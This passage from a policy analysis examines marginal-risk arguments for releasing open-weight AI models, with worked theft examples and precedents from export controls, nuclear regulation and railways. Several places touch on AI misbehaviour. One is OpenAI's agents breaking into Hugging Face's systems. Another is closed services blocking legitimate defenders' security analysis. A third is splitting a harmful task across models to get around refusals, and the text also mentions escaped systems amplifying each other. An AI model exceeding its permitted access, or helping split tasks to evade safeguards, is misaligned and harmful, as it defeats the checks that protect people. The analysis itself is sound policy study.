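Anthropic tried something close to this in April 2026. It judged that its new closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It kept the model from the public and launched Project Glasswing, which gave access to organisations such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation so that they could secure their software first (Anthropic, 2026). About 50 organisations took part at first, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. If open models kept to the four-to-seven-month lag AISI had measured, one with similar skills would appear between August and November.

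According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), participants found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Repairs went slowly in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard shows that by 2 November, Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, many without outside review, and Anthropic knew of 629 fixes, about one for every eight reports. Anthropic says human review is the slowest step. In May it reported that some maintainers had asked it to send flaws more slowly because they needed time to write patches.

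Critics think the project has achieved even less. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck reports that only 217 flaws are marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and that attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws it traces to Anthropic. But the second figure would also be low if the project were working well, because Anthropic withholds the details of a flaw to give maintainers time to fix it. The figure therefore can't show whether defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could exploit them or attackers were never interested.

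A patch protects only the people who install it. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in its October update, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The September update had set a record with nearly 1,000, about ten times the usual monthly number. Administrators have to test and install all of these fixes. Hackaday also describes a Linux flaw that could let an attacker take over some servers remotely. Linux developers fixed it in mid-October, but on 31 October two major distributors, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still listed their versions as vulnerable. A security researcher's scans had found about 2.1 million potentially exposed servers.

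Patches can also help attackers, because they reveal where the flaw was. According to ITPro's *Hackers are using patches to create vulnerability 'maps'* (2026), Terra Security found that the share of open-source fixes reported as broken within 90 days rose from below 0.5% to 2.3% in 2026. Terra didn't directly attribute the rise to AI. Open models are still much worse than Mythos Preview at turning a patch into a working attack. As they catch up, each week a company delays installing a patch will become more dangerous.

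Money helps only if it pays for the step that is delaying the work. According to the Atlantic Council, seven technology companies funded $12.5 million in grants in March 2026 to help maintainers handle the reports. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and later offered $35 million in Claude credits, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Credits can help a maintainer draft a patch, but they don't give a volunteer more hours to check it. Businesses that repaired their own code moved faster, using Claude to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

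### Biology and fraud

Software companies can send a fix to everyone over the internet, but biological defences often require factories, laboratories and government purchasing. Toner, who says she isn't an expert in biosecurity, suggests as examples screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease monitoring and developing vaccines that work against many viruses.

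Governments could put some of these measures in place within a buffer of a few months. They could buy masks or require more suppliers to screen their customers, although an attacker might then look for a supplier that doesn't. Vaccines take longer. US regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and it took much longer to vaccinate most people. If governments wait for an attack before they start preparing, a four-month head start makes little difference.

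Righetti's estimate of 12,000 extra expected deaths a year would fall by 2,400 if better preparation cut the deaths from each epidemic by a fifth. Screening that stopped some attackers from getting materials would lower the estimate further by reducing the chance of an epidemic.

Defences against fraud can improve quickly in some places and very slowly in others. A bank can change its payment checks for every customer at once, but it can't do much about a customer who trusts a convincing voice on the phone. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped one bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This is a single success chosen by the company that sells the model, so it doesn't show how often such defences work. Some of the best protections may need no AI. For example, if a company requires a second employee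 to approve access to sensitive files, that rule still applies when phishing emails are better written.

### Do defenders need open weights?

In July 2026, technology companies published a joint letter that argued for open-weight models, partly because of the needs of defenders. The copy in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists 25 signatories, and the total had reached 235 by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories acknowledged that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need "access to models with comparable capabilities" to detect and respond to attacks. They also argued that more people can find and fix the flaws in an open model.

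Defenders can get comparable capabilities without open weights, as the members of Project Glasswing did. The case for open weights is therefore strongest for defenders whom closed developers exclude or whose requests they block.

Hugging Face was in that position when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems that month. Its staff wanted AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the agents, which meant submitting real attack commands. Closed services blocked the requests, so the staff ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). This also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company.

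The case shows that open weights can help a defender in an emergency, but trusted access to a closed service could have removed much of the advantage. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, and Anthropic has a similar scheme that relaxes some safeguards for approved security professionals. If Hugging Face had already had such access, GLM-5.2 would have added less, though running it would still have kept the data in-house. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed services. It recommended that, before an attack, defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves.

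Amodei answered the letter on Anthropic's website. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that they increase competition and give customers more control. But he rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. His main example was biology, where he worried that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon while defence takes years. He wanted mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and said China would have to take part for this to work.

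Amodei's distinction between software and biology is sound, but he gave no measurements of the difference. The tests he proposed would settle only part of the question, because a laboratory can test whether a model helps people make a virus, but not how soon a government could manufacture and distribute a vaccine. The Next Web found his position coherent but noted that it suits Anthropic commercially.

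### Counting only the defences that exist

A model can find software flaws and help fix them, but this prevents attacks only if people have the time to write and install the fixes. If they don't, a developer that subtracts the attacks the fixes would have prevented will understate the marginal risk. In the theft table, it would report −5 thefts when the true figure is 5.

An analyst can avoid this mistake by calculating the marginal risk first with the defences already in use, then with planned ones that have a budget, a completion date and someone responsible for them. A defence that is only a proposal belongs in neither calculation. If the new checks in the theft example will take six months to install everywhere, the release adds 2.5 thefts in the first half of the year and prevents 2.5 in the second. The estimate for the first year is zero, even though some people lose money before the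 release prevents thefts from others.

The people who bear the early losses may not be the ones who benefit later. Large companies can join programmes such as Project Glasswing or hire staff to run an open model. A small business usually can't, and its systems may depend on a supplier that is slow to install patches. A developer that bases its estimate of the harm from a model like Kimi K3 on a large bank's defences will underestimate the harm to small, weakly defended companies.

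## Can small marginal risks add up to a large one?

Many small increases in risk can add up to a large one even if every developer estimates its own share correctly. In the theft example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, and 20 succeed with web search alone. Suppose developers publish ten open models, each slightly better than the one before, and each adds 5 thefts a year. After the tenth release there are 70 thefts a year, 50 of them due to the models.

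Each of the ten releases raises the thieves' chance of success by half a percentage point over the best model already out. If the limit is one point per release, all ten pass.

| Release | Thefts a year before it | Thefts a year after it | Added by this release | Added since web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20 | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| 2nd | 25 | 30 | 5 | 10 |
| 5th | 40 | 45 | 5 | 25 |
| 10th | 65 | 70 | 5 | 50 |

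The harm also builds up over time because nobody can withdraw the older models. If one of these models comes out at the start of each year, and each developer reports at most 5 extra thefts a year, the yearly total rises from 5 in the first year to 50 in the tenth, or 275 over the decade.

A limit set as a percentage of current harm is looser still. If each release may raise thefts by a tenth, the first may add 2 thefts a year, but the twentieth may add about 12, bringing the total to about 135 a year. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that small increases can compound in this way, and asks developers to review periodically whether the trend should change their threshold for release.

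OpenAI's harm-tuned gpt-oss scored 3 to 5 points higher on biology tests than an open DeepSeek model that was only about ten weeks older. Ten steps of that size would add 30 to 50 points, though test scores don't translate directly into harm. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of small steps could reach OpenAI's "High" or "Critical" danger levels without any clear jump along the way.

### Cutting one large step into small ones

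A developer can also get a large increase in risk past a per-release limit by splitting it across several releases. Suppose a company has trained a model that would raise thefts from 20 to 70. That is an increase of five percentage points, so the model fails a one-point limit. If the company instead publishes ten successively stronger versions, one a month, each adds half a point and passes, and thieves have the full model nine months after the first release.

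The company doesn't have to intend this. Z.AI published GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2, and such frequent updates are normal. An analyst who compares each version only with the last can't tell an ordinary release schedule from an evasive one.

The LessWrong post that compared AI developers to careless virus laboratories is apparently by David Scott Krueger, an AI researcher. He wrote that a developer can shrink the marginal risk of each step by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. A limit on how fast risk may rise would stop a single developer from doing this, but he hadn't seen anybody propose one. Giving each company its own limit wouldn't be enough, since ten companies that each raise the risk by 1% a month together raise it by about 10% a month.

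Small steps are also much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2.5% success rate from the 2% rate with web search, researchers would need about 14,000 people in each group. Distinguishing 7% from 2% would take only about 270 in each group. An ordinary trial could therefore detect the total increase from ten releases, but only if it compared the tenth model to web search rather than to the ninth model.

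### When a riskier model is already available

Some companies reserve the right to loosen their safeguards if a competitor's equally capable model has weaker ones. According to GovAI, the total risk of misuse stays level in that situation only if at least three things are true:

- Attackers know that the riskier model exists and can help them.
- Attackers can switch to it with little effort.
- Attackers gain nothing by using the two models together.

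GovAI considers the first two questionable and the last unlikely. Suppose thieves succeed 5% of the time with the riskier model and 3% of the time with a popular, well-guarded one. If 600 thieves use the riskier model and 400 use the popular one because they have never heard of the riskier model or can't get it to run, there are 42 thefts a year. If the popular model's company then drops its safeguards to match the riskier model, the 400 also succeed 5% of the time, and thefts rise to 50 even though the company only copied an existing standard.

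Attackers can also combine models that look safe separately, as Jones and colleagues argue in a 2024 paper cited by GovAI, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. For example, a criminal could split up a harmful task, giving the difficult but harmless-looking technical parts to a capable closed model and the openly criminal parts to a weaker open model that never refuses.

A hypothetical crime with two steps shows how much this can matter. The criminal must complete both, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each one.

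| Tools | Hard technical step | Openly criminal step | Whole crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Capable closed model that refuses the criminal step | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Weak open model that refuses nothing | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Both models | 50% | 40% | 20% |

A developer who compares the open model with the closed one will find the open model slightly less useful to criminals and report no added risk. But if the closed model is already available, publishing the open one raises the criminals' success rate from 5% to 20%. The developer can avoid this mistake by testing what an attacker could do with the new model and existing ones together. That takes more work, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of models.

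The three conditions concern deliberate misuse. GovAI thinks the total risk is even less likely to stay level for loss of control, because each risky system adds its own chance of it, and systems that escaped might amplify each other's behaviour or exchange code. It is less clear that open weights increase this risk. Z.AI and Concordia AI left loss of control out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it more likely than closed release does.

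### A fast slide and a slow one

GovAI describes a "race to the bottom" as one way safety standards could fall even if every company measured its own marginal risk perfectly. One company abandons a safeguard and the others quickly follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage, so the least responsible company in effect sets the standard for everyone.

Suppose five companies run equally capable closed models and each serves 200 of the 1,000 thieves. With good filters, 3% of thieves succeed, which makes 30 thefts a year. One company drops most of its filters, 5% of its thieves succeed, and the total rises to 34. The other four then argue that thieves could go to that company anyway, and drop most of their filters too. The total reaches 50. Each company added 4 thefts, but the last four could have reported adding none.

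In GovAI's other scenario, the "boiling frog", the companies all loosen their filters gradually. Suppose all five do so a little every three months, and the thieves' success rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point each time. After five years it has gone from 3% to 5%, and there are again 50 thefts a year, though each company added only a fifth of a theft to the yearly total in any one quarter. GovAI expects the public to react more slowly to a gradual decline, though researchers or journalists might still notice the trend. It considers both scenarios plausible unless a regulator or some other body monitors the total.

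Errors in estimating marginal risk also add up if they all lean the same way, whereas random errors would partly cancel over many releases. GovAI notes that companies may overrate their own safeguards and underrate those of competitors, and that commercial pressure could strengthen this bias. If each of the ten open releases added 7 thefts a year while its developer reported 5, there would be 90 thefts a year after the tenth release instead of 70.

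### When one developer's share looks small

Krueger's main objection is moral. He argues that people don't normally accept "everyone else is doing it" as an excuse for putting lives at risk, and that companies should be coordinating to avoid building unacceptably dangerous systems. He also argues that because only about three to ten companies develop the most advanced AI, one company's share of the risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. If the total includes a serious chance of human extinction, even a tenth of it is far too much.

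A commenter replied that one developer's share can be much smaller than that. In the commenter's scenario, each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and a 10% chance of having made it safe by then. Whether everyone survives depends on whether the first developer to build such an AI has made it safe.

| Number of developers | Chance that somebody builds it | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
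|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

With three developers, each can correctly say that stopping alone would lower the risk by only 2.88 points. Those three figures add up to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the risk the developers create together. The harm is overdetermined, meaning it has more causes than it needs. The ten open releases don't have this problem, because each developer measures from where the last one stopped and the increases add up to the full 50. In the commenter's scenario, each developer treats the other two as already there, so most of the risk isn't attributed to anyone.

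Krueger accepted the correction and added that his rough estimate works better when the risk is small. If each of three developers independently had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 2.97%, and the third developer would add 0.98 points, almost exactly a third of it. He also pointed out that the risks aren't independent, because the companies use similar technology. In the extreme case, either all of their systems go wrong or none do. Three developers then create no more risk than one, so each can claim that it adds no risk.

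The commenter's arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't make the situation safer. Each share is small only because catastrophe is nearly certain whatever one developer does. In another exchange in the thread, a commenter said that people who work on advanced AI justify it by hoping to improve the odds of a good outcome, and don't rely on marginal risk. Krueger answered that he was criticising the use of marginal risk in policy, where he thinks it justifies unacceptable risks, and not individuals' reasons.

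### How courts treat shared causes

Courts have already dealt with overdetermined harm. In GovAI's asbestos example, exposure at any two of five mines is enough to kill a worker, so four of the mines would have to protect him to save his life.

The usual legal test asks whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. Under that test, the worker could sue all five mines and lose every case. Courts that drop the test and hold every mine liable give each one a reason to protect its workers, even though no mine could have prevented the illness on its own.

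GovAI thinks AI companies could face similar claims, for example if someone used several models to make fake sexual images of one person. A company that had weakened its existing safeguards to match a competitor would struggle to defend itself, because it couldn't argue that the risk was unforeseeable. GovAI didn't attempt a full legal analysis.

The asbestos analogy is strongest when attackers combine models, or when several companies' loosened safeguards each helped the same criminal. Every mine in the example exposed the worker to asbestos, but a thief who could have used any of ten similar models may have used only one, in which case the other nine contributed nothing to that theft. Victims would also have to find out which models the criminal used, which is difficult if the model ran on a private machine. The threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest harms, because no company could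 pay for an epidemic that killed millions of people.

### Rare and enormous harms

A tail risk is a very unlikely but very large harm, and even one release's contribution to it is hard to measure. If 150 people try a task in a trial and nobody succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 2%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, researchers would need about three million participants with no successes.

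Other industries set limits at this level without observing the events directly. According to Koessler and colleagues, US aviation rules say that failures which prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once per billion flight-hours. Confirming that by observation would require one aircraft to fly without such a failure for about 340,000 years, so engineers calculate the rate instead. Ziosi and colleagues describe how nuclear analysts trace an accident back to its possible causes and follow each initial fault forward to its possible outcomes. Analysts of AI misuse have much less to work with, because there is little or no historical data on the rarest and most severe harms. Ziosi and colleagues suggest that expert judgement may have to fill the gap, but say that its proper use and limits are underexplored for advanced AI.

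A very unlikely attack can account for most of the expected loss if it would do enough damage. Suppose a new open model adds 5 thefts a year, costing $50,000 in total, and a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an attack that causes $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss from the attack is $1 million a year, twenty times the loss from theft. If the chance is instead one in a hundred million, the expected loss is $10,000 a year and theft matters more. The conclusion depends on a probability that no trial can measure, but an analyst who leaves it out is in effect assuming it is zero.

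Ten years without an epidemic would be weak evidence that AI help had made no difference. In Righetti's model of lone attackers, AI help raises the yearly probability of an epidemic nearly sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1%. The chance of ten years without an epidemic is about 98.5% at the lower rate and still about 90% at the higher rate.

Large invented losses can also be misused to justify banning almost any model, for example by multiplying a made-up probability by the loss of civilisation. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) note that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and tend to give a very broad range instead of a clear threshold. An analyst can at least make such an estimate open to criticism by stating each step of the attack, its probability and the range around it,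 as Righetti did.

### What defenders of the marginal approach reply

Defenders of the marginal approach can reply that relying on total risk is worse, because it is harder to estimate than added risk. GovAI criticises how companies use competitors as a baseline, but agrees that marginal risk is generally easier to measure and that comparing a model with some baseline is sensible. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, but a comparison between two models can be informative even if nobody knows the absolute probabilities.

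This reply is partly right. An experiment can show that a model raises criminals' success rate from 2% to 5% even if nobody knows whether they make 100 attempts a year or 10,000. But releasing the model would add 3 thefts a year in the first case and 300 in the second. Developers who report only the success rates leave out the number of attempts, which is the hard part of the estimate. Estimating marginal risk properly requires much of the same information as estimating total risk.

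The other reply is that a government that blames the tenth open model for all 50 added thefts may neglect measures that reduce the total. Security checks at banks that stop a fifth of all thefts would prevent 14 a year, nearly three times as many as withholding that model. Blaming the latest developer also punishes a small company for harm that mostly came from the nine earlier models. Z.AI and Concordia AI accept the related point that a model which only repeats cheap and available capabilities adds very little risk.

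This is a good argument against using the total to ban the tenth model, but it applied equally to each of the nine earlier ones. A regulator who looked only at the next release would have found 5 thefts each time and allowed it. To prevent the other 45, somebody would have had to set a limit on the total early and count each release towards it.

### Three ways to limit the total

Koessler and colleagues discuss absolute limits, which set how much risk is too much, whatever its source. The UK nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In the theft example, a government might set a limit of 60 thefts a year. The eighth release would just stay within that limit, but the ninth would exceed it, however little it added.

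Such a limit makes it harder for a company to change its idea of acceptable risk after seeing the results. But it relies on estimates that Koessler and colleagues call highly unreliable, and it gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They recommend that companies use risk limits mainly to help decide which model capabilities should trigger extra protection, and then base most decisions on tests of those capabilities. They think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to set the limits. Raman and colleagues would also add a margin of safety, so that if an estimate could be wrong by 10 thefts, developers would stop at 50 instead of 60.

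An absolute limit on total harm also has to be divided among developers. If the only rule is that total thefts may not pass 60, the first eight developers use up the allowance and the rest get nothing, so companies have a reason to publish quickly. A recession could also push thefts past 60, and the rule would then block models that had nothing to do with the rise.

A fixed baseline avoids that problem by testing each model against the same starting point. With web search as the baseline and a limit of one percentage point, the first two open releases pass and the third fails, because it raises the success rate from 2% to 3.5%. Splitting a large increase into small ones no longer gets around the limit. But if one developer ignores the rule and publishes a model with a 7% success rate, the rule still stops everybody else from publishing models at 5%, even though these would add almost no risk.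 The rule also tests each model by itself, so it misses combinations like the one that raised the success rate from 5% to 20%.

Some environmental regulators cap the running total of added harm, and a similar cap could apply to the harm that models have added since a chosen date. Under a cap of 30 thefts a year, six releases that each added 5 would reach the cap. A seventh developer would have to wait, or offset its 5 thefts by paying for bank checks that prevented at least as many. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar principle in established risk management, where an added risk may be acceptable if risk has been reduced by at least as much elsewhere. The offset would have to work in practice before the release, and it might protect different people from those the model harms.

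A cap is hard to apply because it requires tracking how much risk each model adds. The companies are competitors, each addition is too small for an ordinary trial to check, and a developer gains by reporting a low figure. A regulator could avoid much of this problem by measuring the total directly, with a trial every year or two that gave one group all the available open models and the other only web search. In the theft example, about 270 people in each group would be enough to detect the full rise to 7%. A trial that size could easily miss a rise to 5%, the level the cap allows. Detecting that would take about 600 people in each group. Neither trial would account for new attackers or rare catastrophes.

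If the total risk passed the cap, a regulator couldn't bring it down by withdrawing a model, because copies of published weights would stay in use. Z.AI and Concordia AI say that if a published model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, the response has to move to the wider ecosystem, which in practice means better defences. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* asks developers to prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. For open models, that preparation has to begin well before the total reaches the cap, because defences against one release may take longer to put in place than the next release takes to arrive.

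## How have earlier regulators used tests of added risk?

Zuckerberg replied to Harris that the information was already on the internet. Exporters have made a similar argument to American officials for decades, saying the government shouldn't block a sale if the buyer can get something just as good from another country. Regulators of nuclear reactors, railways and medical devices also compare new risks with existing ones, and some have settled questions that remain open for AI models.

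### Foreign availability

Export controls require companies to get a licence before they sell certain goods or technologies abroad. During the Cold War, American companies complained that a refused licence could lose them a sale without depriving the Soviet military, which would buy a Japanese or European machine instead. The Export Administration Act of 1979 let companies make this argument through a test called foreign availability. The detailed procedure is in *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The procedure is still based on the 1979 act, although Congress repealed most of that act in 2018.

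The Secretary of Commerce must find that all four of these conditions hold:

- The country can actually get the item.
- The item comes from a source outside the United States.
- It is of comparable quality to the American one.
- Enough of it is available to make the American control ineffective.

Comparable quality covers an item's function, technical approach, performance, lifespan and anything else relevant to the reason for the control. For a country the United States regards as an adversary, a quantity is sufficient if it meets the country's military needs. Suppose such a country needs 200 precision machine tools and foreign makers can supply 30. Even if the foreign tools are excellent, an American refusal to sell leaves the country 170 short, so the control works.

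The quantity condition would matter little for model weights, because they can be copied without limit. The decision would depend almost entirely on quality, and the definition points to the right comparison. If the government controlled a model because of its hacking ability, officials would have to ask whether a foreign model is as good at hacking, and a similar score on general tests wouldn't be enough.

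The item must also be available now, so a product that a foreign company only plans to make doesn't seem to count under this wording. Anthropic's old policy, by contrast, allowed the company to consider a competitor that was about to pass a danger threshold.

The exporter first submits evidence, such as foreign catalogues, sales receipts or eyewitness accounts of the item in use. If the evidence is credible, the Bureau of Industry and Security investigates further, with help from the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies. The Secretary must decide within four months of the start of that assessment. A finding of foreign availability normally ends the control on the item or allows the particular sale, but the President can keep the control for national security reasons. In that case, the government must negotiate with the supplying countries to cut off the foreign source.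 If the talks fail, it must lift the control, generally within 18 months.

The rules also limit the combined effect of individual approvals. An exporter whose licence the bureau has refused can use foreign availability to get that one sale approved. But the Secretary may not approve a series of such sales that together give a country enough of the item to defeat the control, so each approval has to be judged by the total the country would then have.

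Few claims have succeeded. In 1989 Commerce lifted controls on a class of desktop computers, over the Pentagon's objections, after finding that Soviet-bloc buyers could get comparable machines elsewhere. In 2015 it found that China could get comparable equipment for etching silicon wafers. Exporters rarely file claims. *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request*, a paperwork notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security, estimated that there would be only two submissions and that each would take 255 hours to prepare. This suggests that the procedure is too slow and costly for most exporters, who can also lobby for a change to the control list, though it doesn't show what share of claims succeed.

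A finding of foreign availability isn't permanent either, because the bureau may reopen it if the facts change. In December 2024, the United States placed new controls on certain etching tools that can make advanced chips.

### Encryption in the 1990s

The best-known dispute about foreign availability took place mostly outside this procedure. Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, and until late 1996 the State Department controlled the export of strong encryption as a munition. Software companies could easily export mass-market products only if the keys were short, at first 40 bits. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key is about 65,000 times harder to guess than a 40-bit one.

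Companies argued that foreigners could already get strong encryption. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released his encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. By 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, and at least 167 of those products used strong methods.

The statutory test couldn't help these companies because, when President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's control in November 1996, he determined that exporting it could harm national security even if comparable foreign products existed. The Bureau of Industry and Security still excludes encryption products from mandatory foreign availability reviews.

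The government loosened the controls anyway. In January 2000 it began to let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries, after a one-time technical review. It also let people publish encryption source code online if they notified the government. Foreign availability was one of several reasons. American software companies were lobbying hard against the controls, and members of Congress were backing bills to end them. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the restrictions on publishing source code violated the right to free speech, though the full court later agreed to rehear the case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, had also built a machine that could break a 56-bit key in less than three days, which made the permitted products look weak.

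The companies' count of foreign products showed that determined buyers could get strong encryption, but it didn't show that most people abroad were using it. Until 2000, export controls probably kept strong encryption out of many copies of American software, which millions of people used for reasons other than security. Open models raise the same question of whether attackers use the best tool available or the easiest one to get. But the encryption case is less useful for judging harm, because strong encryption protects its users against crime, while a model that writes cyberattacks can be used against anyone.

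### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration applied similar reasoning to AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, restricted exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of some model weights. Companies would need a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, except to trusted users in 18 allied countries and some of those countries' companies elsewhere. The bureau did not restrict smaller models because copies were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones. It judged that controls on them would be "ineffective", a word also used in the foreign availability test.

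The rule put no controls on open weights. The bureau knew of no open model trained with that much computing power, and it believed the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones. It also judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks "for now", and said the government would keep watching for greater risks, as NTIA had recommended. The White House stressed in a fact sheet on the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the rule did not inhibit the publication of open weights in any way.

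The exemption also had a legal reason unrelated to how dangerous the models were. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, published software and technology fall outside these export regulations. The exemption is therefore weaker evidence that the marginal risk was low than it first appears.

The rule's treatment of closed models was closer to a true marginal test. The bureau exempted any closed model that the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department judged less capable than the best open model. It reasoned that nobody with hostile aims would steal a weaker model when they could download a stronger one for free.

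Suppose the best open model scores 70 on general tests and three large closed models score 60, 75 and 85. Companies need a licence to export the two closed models that score above 70. If someone then releases an open model that scores 80, only the model scoring 85 still needs one. Each stronger open release therefore widens the exemption, and one careless developer can loosen the control for everyone. Under the older test, an item had to come from outside the United States, but an American company's open model could also trigger this exemption.

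The comparison depended on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, which is a weakness. A closed model could score below the best open one overall and still be better at designing a virus or breaking into a network, which would give a thief a good reason to steal it. The bureau also let people train an open model further with up to 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and sometimes more, without bringing it under the control. That is a fifth of the licensing threshold, and further training can add considerable ability, as it did when Z.AI turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3.

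Still, the bureau was deciding only where companies could send and store weights. It did not newly restrict customers who used a closed model through a website or programming interface. Its reasoning therefore applies to protection against theft, not to misuse filters, a distinction the EU's Code of Practice also draws.

The rule never took full effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, but the Trump administration began rescinding it on 13 May, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security objected that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries that the rule treated as second-tier. The Bureau planned to formalise the withdrawal by regulation and replace the rule later. The withdrawal ended the licensing requirement for closed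 weights before anyone could learn whether the moving exemption worked. It made little difference to open models, which the rule had not restricted.

### Nuclear plants: a limit that depends on the total

Operators of US nuclear plants sometimes ask to change how they run them, for example by testing backup generators less often. Such changes may raise the chance of core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and begins to fail. Since 1998 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used its Regulatory Guide 1.174 to help judge many of these requests. Koessler and colleagues point out that it is unusual for a regulator to use risk limits to help decide which safety measures are adequate.

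The operator first estimates the plant's core-damage frequency, the expected number of core-damage accidents per year. It does this with a computer model of the many ways that pumps, valves, power supplies and people can fail. It then calculates the frequency again with the change in place. The guide treats the increase differently depending on its size and on the plant's total:

- If the increase is below 1 in a million per year, the NRC will normally consider it whatever the total. But if the total looks considerably higher than 100 in a million, the operator should concentrate on lowering it.
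- If the increase is between 1 and 10 in a million, the NRC will consider it only if the total is reasonably shown to stay below 100 in a million.
- If the increase is above 10 in a million, the NRC will normally refuse it.

Suppose less frequent generator tests would add 5 in a million to a plant's yearly risk. A plant at 40 in a million could reasonably expect approval, because it would end up at 45, but the regulator would normally refuse the same change at a plant already at 150 in a million. The guide has similar limits, ten times stricter, for accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can get away.

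An operator might try to get a large increase in risk approved in pieces. Ten changes that each add 0.9 in a million would each count as very small, but together they would add 9 in a million. The guide therefore asks operators to track the cumulative effect of their changes, and NRC staff look at the trend when they consider the next request. A small enough increase in risk isn't sufficient for approval, because operators must also preserve backup protections and safety margins and then monitor the results.

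This is close to what a cap on cumulative AI risk would need, but two features of nuclear power make it easier to apply there. Each plant has its own risk total, and one operator is responsible for all of it. Thieves can use any open model, so many developers share responsibility for the total harm. The NRC can also order an operator to reverse a change that turns out badly, but nobody can recall model weights once they are published.

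Even the nuclear guide sets no limit on the total national risk. If each of the roughly 94 American reactors had a 100 in a million chance of core damage per year, the chance of core damage somewhere in the country would be about 0.9% a year. The risk estimates are also uncertain, but engineers can base many of them on decades of records of how often particular parts fail, which analysts of AI misuse lack.

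### European railways: at least as safe overall

European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good". According to GovAI, it means a new system "must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art". Because the test applies to the whole system, a railway builder may accept more risk in one part if it reduces the risk elsewhere by at least as much.

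Suppose that on an existing metro line, 0.3 passengers per 100 million journeys die in collisions and 0.1 die in accidents at the doors. A new driverless line cuts collision deaths to 0.1 but raises door deaths to 0.2. The total falls from 0.4 to 0.3, so the new line passes even though its doors are more dangerous.

EU rules on railway risk assessment, adopted in 2013, let a builder justify a change by comparing it with a similar existing system, but only if that system has proved acceptably safe in use and the regulator would still approve it today. The builder has to carry out the comparison, and an independent body checks it.

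AI companies that compare themselves with a less careful competitor are doing almost the reverse. GovAI finds it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to let it relax safety measures because a rival had killed more passengers. A few scientific fields come closer to the AI companies' reasoning. If several laboratories already work with a virus, biosafety officials may consider the risk added by one more fairly low, but those laboratories work under strict oversight.

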